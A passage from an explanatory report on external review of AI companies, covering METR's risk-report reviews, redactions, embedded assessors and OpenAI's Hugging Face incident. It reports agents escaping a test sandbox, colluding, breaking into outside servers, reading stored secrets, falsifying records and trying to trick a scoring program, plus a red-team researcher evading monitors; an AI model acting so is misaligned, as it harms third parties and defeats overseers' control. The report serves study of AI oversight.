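METR also tried to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed. It arranged private interviews with staff who had not seen the answers, but had interviewed only one person by the time of publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but one volunteer is very little evidence about a company with more than a thousand staff.

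METR was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, citing a survey of how its staff used them. METR, which saw non-public material, found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noted that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Even a unanimous result from a small survey would be weak evidence. If 15 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not replace a researcher, the share of staff who disagreed could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

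METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR then saw Anthropic's planned changes and still judged the argument inadequate in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. A company that quoted only METR's agreement with the conclusion would mislead readers about the review.

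Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal version of the August 2026 report alone, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers with so little access cannot discover an incident that the report leaves out, but they can check whether its claims support one another, for example by asking whether monitoring would catch repeated sabotage if a model could tell when nobody was watching.

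METR had much better access when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other data, which it used in judging that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic had some control over what reviewers published. It checked the 2025 review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, but changed nothing. It had an explicit right to veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions.

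### Reviewers inside the company

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the 2025 pilot report separately from METR. According to Anthropic, the team and other technical employees could read all the redacted text, and the company asked the team whether the redactions were appropriate. Both reviews led to edits, which mostly clarified the existing situation and did not add safeguards.

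Internal reviewers can recognise when a report overstates how well something works, and they know whom to ask, but they may also share the company's assumptions. For instance, if all the technical staff believed that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought, an internal reviewer might see no reason to ask about it.

The copy of Claude Mythos 5 that reviewed the August 2026 report could search more of Anthropic's records than an outside reviewer normally sees. The Next Web reports that the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and that Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. Claude began by pointing out that it had a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

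One of its criticisms concerned repeated failures of a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training. Some evaluations had leaked into the training data, which makes good results on them less convincing. Anthropic accepted the criticism and said the point would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

A 24-minute review by a model is quick enough to repeat for every draft. However, the model can't find a problem that nobody wrote down, and it may share the blind spots of the models under assessment. If it had hidden aims, it might also have a motive to overlook evidence of them. Using another developer's model would reduce that danger, but Anthropic would have to let a competitor's product read its internal messages.

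The table compares what each reviewer was in a good position to notice.

| Reviewer | Material | Well placed to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 pilot | Unredacted report, internal data and written answers | Weak reasoning and doubtful answers about training | Problems unknown to the staff who answered |
| METR, February 2026 section | Report and additional non-public material | Errors in the survey and gaps in the argument | Evidence that Anthropic had not collected |
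| METR, August 2026 misalignment section | Internal report only | Claims that conflict or lack support | Incidents missing from the report |
| Stress-Testing team, 2025 pilot | Unredacted report and knowledge of the company | Overstated technical claims | Assumptions that colleagues share |
| Claude, August 2026 | Report, messages, documents and code | Differences between the report and internal records | Anything unwritten, and faults it shares with other Claude models |

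Some problems don't show up even in good records. The setting that stopped Anthropic's filters against biological weapons from running on contractors' conversations also switched off logging, according to The Next Web. A reviewer who read every alert would have found nothing wrong. The gap would have been easier to see in a list of every way people could reach the models, with the number of users and the safeguards for each. About 50,000 people had access through the contractors' platforms, so a missing filter in that entry would have been hard to overlook.

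When a reviewer asks for raw records, the organisation may find a problem while gathering them. Anthropic came across the transcripts of the fourth break-in by its models, which its own search had missed, while assembling material for METR.

### Assurance levels

Readers need to know how much a review can establish, because reviewers may report that they agree with an assessment after either a week of tests or a long investigation inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how far readers can rely on the result. They differ from Charnock's access levels, which describe what an evaluator receives.

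At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. Their conclusions apply to that system and depend on the information being accurate. At AAL-2, they see more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company, including its internal use of AI. At AAL-3, they would assume even less. At AAL-4, they would check continuously instead of once, and could rule out deception by the company that was serious enough to change their conclusions.

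Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. METR's work on GPT-5 seems to fit AAL-1, because it covered one model and relied on OpenAI's unverified answers. METR's later investigations, with much wider access to Anthropic's data, come closer to AAL-2. On this scale, no current review can rule out that a determined company has misled its reviewers.

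The proposal would also have auditors list the conditions on which a finding depends, so that the finding lapses when any of them no longer holds. In the password case, a reviewer might accept the estimate of four cases a year only while agents have no access to further customer databases and the block remains switched on. If a team connected another database in March, nobody could still cite the January review.

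More than 40 people contributed to the paper, some of them from organisations that assess AI companies and could gain influence or income from more audits. To address conflicts of interest, the paper calls for auditors to disclose financial relationships and to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. It still depends on companies to grant that access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could reduce that dependence because it can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so by August 2026.

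### Why companies redact, and how reviewers can report it

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information from the public. It could help people with harmful intentions, or it could be commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

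Thieves can also target reviewers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. Two months later, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Companies can limit the danger without refusing access, for example by having reviewers read secret documents on the premises or by giving them accounts that expire automatically.

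For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic asked METR to comment on its redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were convincing, whether Anthropic had balanced secrecy and public interest reasonably, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and METR thought them justified. Of the redacted material, only the details of how Opus 4 differed from an earlier model and from Opus 4.1 mattered to METR's assessment. At METR's suggestion, the public version described what kind of evidence Anthropic had shared about these differences.

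A year later, Anthropic removed much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the argument has gaps.

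The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report show how redaction can change a reader's impression. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speed-up of just under two times and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast. The public wording, "not yet twice as fast", would be just as correct if the figure were 1.3.

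A useful redaction statement therefore has to tell readers what kind of evidence is missing, not just how much, why the company removed it, and whether the reviewer would have reached the same conclusion without it. One sentence can be enough when little is at stake. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. In the password case, a reviewer who could not publish the monitor's catch rate could still disclose that the whole estimate depended on it.

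A developer that can veto publication can keep a whole review from the public, which goes further than redacting evidence. OpenAI had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not alter its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

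If a company has the right to block reviewers' conclusions, favourable reviews are weaker evidence, even if the company rarely uses that right. Suppose reviewers write ten reviews, four of them critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reviews, only one of them critical. In its later work with Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended significantly on them.

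Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that even a good statement about secret evidence is not enough. She thinks the science of measuring the risk of losing control of AI is so young that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't examine. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that publication alone cannot solve the problem, because some details should stay confidential and need experts to interpret them.

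Companies can reasonably publish some kinds of evidence more fully than others. Figures on how fast AI improves a company's research may reveal methods that competitors want, and Anthropic redacted these figures most heavily. The share of agent sessions that a monitor reads, or the number of serious incidents in a quarter, would help competitors much less, so commercial secrecy would not be a good enough reason to withhold them.

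## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Until 2026, outside assessors mostly tested one model at a time, shortly before its release and over an internet connection. Such tests cannot show whether the company's monitor covers the sales department's agents, or whether anybody answers an alert at night. Apollo Research says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model also could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development.

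Assessors have therefore started to examine whole companies at intervals, and to send staff to work on the companies' premises.

### METR's pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought.
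2. Each company supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote a public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR was more independent than in some earlier work because the companies had no veto, although OpenAI again had one over the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

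METR asked whether agents could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, copies of an agent might keep working on the company's computers after staff believe they have shut them down. METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

*Means* covers what the agents can do. METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use of agents. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure, and another was to work out how to mimic sunlight. Agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or finding security flaws. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, skills an agent would need to stay hidden from a company that was looking for it.

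*Motive* covers whether agents would attempt something harmful. METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user intended and how much the agent had done to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. However, an agent that strongly pursues a passing grade already has a reason to get around a safeguard, even if it isn't seeking power.

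*Opportunity* covers whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. The companies' monitors had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. The most direct evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, and models at that time had to do such planning in their chain of thought. This is less reassuring now than it was in March, because OpenAI has since found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring.

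METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. "Plausibly" could mean a chance of 5% or 50%, so the upper limit on what the agents could do is the more useful finding. METR expected that limit to rise substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A company that releases a major model about every 110 days could replace its best model twice between the two exercises.

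### What METR left out

METR writes that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left after seeing a draft of its private report.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that companies removed interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

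METR depends on the companies' cooperation, and this also affected the wording. It objected to relatively few redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader of the summary commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

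METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes that easier to believe. The compromises probably did little to weaken the general finding about rogue deployments, because the omitted claims were marginal to it. They did more to reduce the pressure the report could put on companies, because one with poor monitoring could take part alongside three others without being singled out for criticism.

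### Why assessors want to work on the premises

In an *embedded assessment*, outsiders work on the company's premises with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the on-site inspections common in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

Their main argument is that assessors working on site can see more sensitive material with less danger of a leak. A remote assessor needs a password or key that works over the internet, and anyone who steals it may get the same access. An assessor in the office can use the company's own devices in a locked room. She can also examine the monitoring system the company is running, rather than a copy built for her that may be out of date by the following week.

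In March 2026, a researcher from METR, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks at Anthropic in the first such assessment of an AI company's internal systems. The researcher found several weaknesses that Anthropic's staff had missed, including one that made monitors much less likely to read some agent activity. METR called that fault "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Later that year, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and also found weaknesses that the company's staff had missed. Two exercises by one or two people cannot show how many faults remain.

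Assessors already working inside a company also save time after an incident, because the company doesn't have to negotiate a contract and explain its systems first. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site to investigate the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in.

After that break-in, the heads of two companies promised much more. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

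### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for setting the scope of the work, resolving disputes, talking to employees, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing findings.

Apollo Research has the broadest task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will test four claims:

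- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- No model has attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, along with transcripts and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. On 14 October, METR published a proposal for assessing companies' controls, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitors.

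Goodfire will use its tools for reading models' internal activity to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a company that helps repair a training run is badly placed to judge the result impartially.

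Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests is the shortest of the four and draws on the least material. Transluce's staff get a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, along with selected tests, many old transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. It expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

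The table sets two of these agreements beside the terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| Term | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Recommended by Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Quality of selected alignment tests | At least monitoring, agents' permissions and alignment |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks | Continuous |
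| What the company may redact | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Sensitive information, narrowly defined |
| Further limit on publication | Staff conversations need confirmation | No results on internal-only models | None, and the assessor keeps editorial control |
| Public reports | Two | One | At least one a quarter |

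These terms are better than OpenAI's old ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with earlier assessors. Assessors had to submit publications for written approval, and one contract treated its own terms as confidential. Apollo Research and Transluce can now tell readers what conditions they worked under and how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

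The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness, because the case for embedding assessors rests largely on the risks of internal use. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its users in one test out of ten, the board's Safety and Security Committee would learn of it from the unredacted report, but the public would not.

### Talking to employees

Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (*attestation* in the agreement) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

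Suppose an engineer tells an assessor over lunch that a monitor was off for a weekend in October. The engineer may have misunderstood, so it is reasonable to want confirmation before publication. But the monitor left no records while it was off, and the assessor may have no other way to prove the gap. The rule therefore gives the company most control over facts that exist only in people's memories. Apollo's right to report a refusal reduces the problem, provided OpenAI has to answer within a fixed time.

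Assessors also need OpenAI's permission for some of these conversations. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must inform OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots."

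An employee will hesitate to report something awkward through a channel that starts by notifying the company. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers only weeks earlier, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" and said the company now wanted to drop it quietly.

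OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good choices and welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but he agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, because a new employee who could read only selected files, speak only to approved colleagues and see no internal messages would struggle to do her job.

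### Trade secrets and staff time

Companies have good reason to be careful about whom they let in, because an assessor working in the office may overhear a discussion of an unannounced product, and employees may tell her things they would never put in a document. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating assessors away from unrelated work, logging what they open, and checking their notes before they take them out of the building. The European Central Bank's inspectors work under similar conditions, in a lockable room with read-only access to the inspected bank's systems.

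Assessors may also take what they know to a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised, and a similar rule could stop an assessor from moving straight to a rival AI company. Assessors might then pose less of a threat to trade secrets than employees, who may be free to leave for a rival at any time.

Legal risk is harder to remove. A court ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an embedded assessor's findings could likewise end up in a lawsuit. While assessments are voluntary, only the companies that host them take this risk. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will largely have to accept it, since the purpose of an assessment is to find things that may be embarrassing. They also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before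 publication. These would make companies more willing to start, but would again let them leave silently, which was a weakness of METR's pilot.

Hosting assessors also takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. The burden on the assessors is probably heavier. Six people working for four months is equivalent to one person working for two years, and that effort covered four questions at one company. Few organisations are qualified to do this work. Continuous assessment of every leading developer would need many more people, or would take them away from tests before release. A company can weigh the work of hosting against the damage a failure could cause. OpenAI reported that the Hugging Face break-in had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

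### Dependence and selective access

Money is the more familiar threat to an assessor's independence. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors whatever their findings, and some declined. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR also takes no payment for evaluations, and it does not need OpenAI's money because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Goodfire's position is more complicated. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

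Companies can influence assessors more through access than through funding, because a donor can replace lost funding but not lost access. METR also uses the access that companies give it for its own research and engineering. An assessor who publishes a harsh report may not be given access again, and can worry about this without any threat from the company. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors became more truthful when somebody other than the factory chose and paid them. OpenAI chose its four assessors, and it must approve the individual Transluce employees who take part. States must likewise consent to each international nuclear inspector, so approval of individual staff is not suspicious in itself. The choice of organisation matters more, and a neutral body could make it.

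A company can also influence the result by choosing what to show the assessor. Suppose it has 40 internal tests, 5 of them badly designed, and lets an assessor examine 10. If the assessor draws the 10 at random, there is a 78% chance of including at least one bad test. If the company picks them, the chance may be zero. Transluce will review "select" evaluations. An assessor could ask for the complete list of tests and draw a sample from it, which would reveal nothing secret about most of them and make a favourable report much more convincing.

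Cotra has a more basic doubt about the terms "verifying" and "auditing", since companies seldom make standardised safety claims that an outsider could show to be false. Apollo's four claims are a step forward because each could turn out to be wrong. But if Apollo finds no attempted subversion during internal use, readers will need to know how it searched to judge how strong that evidence is.

### What a host has to prepare

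A company that wants outside assessors has to do most of the work before they arrive. Drawing on the proposals and the agreements so far, it needs at least:

- a contract that settles access, redactions, legal protection and cooling-off periods, with a deadline for each company decision
- a secure room, company devices and accounts with the same access as staff who do similar work
- a contact person who can arrange interviews and data within days
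- a list of internal systems, tests and monitors, including those the assessors will not see
- a route for disputes that bypasses the managers under review
- a senior employee who must answer the findings

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is one example of how to handle disputes. Disagreements go first to a contact person, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, Transluce can also approach the committee directly. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body for serious concerns that the company does not resolve.

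Companies also need time to repair faults before the public and potential attackers read about them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included time for repairs in the seven principles it published in September. This period should have a fixed end, or a company could delay a damaging report indefinitely by leaving the fault unrepaired.

At the company whose agent copied customer records, for example, an assessor might compare the list of departments that use agents with the monitor's records and discover in her second week that the monitor does not read the finance department's sessions. The contact person arranges an interview with the engineer who set up those agents. The senior employee has 30 days to extend the monitor. After that, the assessor plants a harmless test case in a finance session and checks whether anyone raises an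 alert.

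## Stopping a system and investigating an incident

After a monitor raises an alert, people at the company have to decide whether it is real, limit the damage, find the cause, fix it and tell those affected. Large companies usually have a plan for this work, written for outside intruders and broken software. An agent that exceeds its instructions fits neither description well, so security staff and safety researchers may each assume that the other group is handling it.

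### The work after an alert

The table applies the five steps to the invented case of the agent that copied customer records.

| Step | Who does it | What they do in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The security or safety specialist on duty | Compare the flagged command with the engineer's instruction and judge how serious it is |
| Containment | Security staff and whoever runs the company's computers | End the session, cancel the password and, if necessary, suspend the model |
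| Investigation | Security staff with safety researchers | Find out where the records went and whether other agents did the same |
| Repair | The owners of the database, the model and the monitor | Remove old passwords, retrain the model and close gaps in monitoring |
| Disclosure | Lawyers and senior managers | Tell the customers, and a regulator if the law requires it |

Containment is usually the hardest step because staff have to act before they know much. Ending one session disrupts very little work, so the person on duty should be free to do it alone. Suspending the model is a harder decision. Suppose a four-hour suspension would cost $200,000 in lost work but prevent $5 million of damage if other agents are copying records too. Suspension is then worthwhile if there is more than a 4% chance that they are. A company can calculate this threshold in advance and include it in its plan,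 along with a limit on how long a suspension may last.

Staff should also copy the logs and disks before they wipe the machine that the agent used. Otherwise, investigators may never learn whether the agent sent the records anywhere else. The company has to decide who can approve a restart, preferably someone whose own project isn't waiting for it.

### What OpenAI was monitoring in July 2026

The best-documented incident so far began during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Agents left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the others on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

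OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains which safeguards were missing. Monitors read the chain of thought in many of the company's large training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. The company had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because the testers wanted to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary security software was still running, but it checks for suspicious logins and network traffic, not an agent's plans, so nobody received an alert until the agents' activity started to look like a break-in.

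OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** security software flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** after an internal service failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July.
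- **8 July:** agents had internet access again.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats them as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. The people handling the July failure did not realise how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen similar ones in May.

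Finding the source of an alert does not establish that the agent stayed within its limits, so the people on duty needed to check both. The advice on 27 June is still easy to understand, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, and staff had an innocent explanation once they knew where the activity came from.

### Eleven days to an alert

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

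On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual requests from an internal service's accounts. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some belonging to the security software. They also gained administrator control of a group of research computers.

The next day, investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face had noticed and ended the intrusion about six days before OpenAI received its first useful alert.

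Shutting everything down took longer still. On 20 July staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for messages. By 23 July they had reported stopping all work with models in the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too. A company cannot be sure that it has stopped its models unless it has a complete list of where they are running.

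OpenAI's own staff led the investigation, with help from outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. They found that the test itself was one cause. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The models rarely gave up, and their training had sometimes rewarded them for probing systems they were not supposed to access. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which addresses that cause more directly than a stronger sandbox would.

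### METR's six-day investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on three visits to OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August, totalling six days. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

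They established that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Some agents refused, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI's summary gives looking up solutions online as a primary reason for the agents' attack, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring program into passing them on impossible tasks. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack. The agents already had answers that would have passed, but they were trying to satisfy a further check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

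METR's investigation improved because its staff complained about how incomplete the data was. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the complaint, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. It estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any outside investigator could use this kind of check to find out whether a company has handed over most of the evidence.

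Three people could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Relying on this model was a serious weakness because other copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making mistakes and describing agents' conduct too charitably. METR found no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have noticed one. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small experiments.

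OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR therefore could not assess the May warnings, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's response or its planned repairs. It also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Within these limits, the findings on how the agents cooperated are well supported, but they do not show that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

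The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the fuller investigation METR wants. Investigators would ask whether the agents learned the behaviour in particular training runs, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the causes. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

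OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about wording and redactions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, an online posting of METR's work, blamed OpenAI for the terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents and can compel companies to provide evidence.

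### Pauses, isolation and wider monitoring

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Safety and alignment research had priority. These restrictions were in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the longer delay to the largest training run.

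OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing a model's release for that reason.

OpenAI has taken much of its riskiest research offline. Technical controls now prevent this work from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. If the work needs web pages, agents can use only a controlled service that supplies stored copies. Two separate barriers restrict the network, so a single fault should not let an agent out. These controls protect the outside world even if monitoring misses a problem, so they are particularly useful for models that the company finds hard to monitor.

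For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now also requires monitoring in all training and tests that involve tools. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI says its new monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, the company improved its retrospective analysis using lessons from this incident, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar cases.

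The new rule for the most serious alerts may matter more. OpenAI expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff would have needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI has promised a revised incident plan that will define levels of severity and specify which teams must respond. The plan will also set out who can pause work, isolate systems, notify people outside the company and approve a restart. In June, Carlucci and colleagues had found that developers' public documents named nobody who could pause or restrict a model. OpenAI's plan is meant to fill that gap, but the company's technical report does not name the positions that will hold these powers.

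### How a 35-second stop works

In July, staff had no quick way to find and stop every test of a particular kind. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, introduces a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

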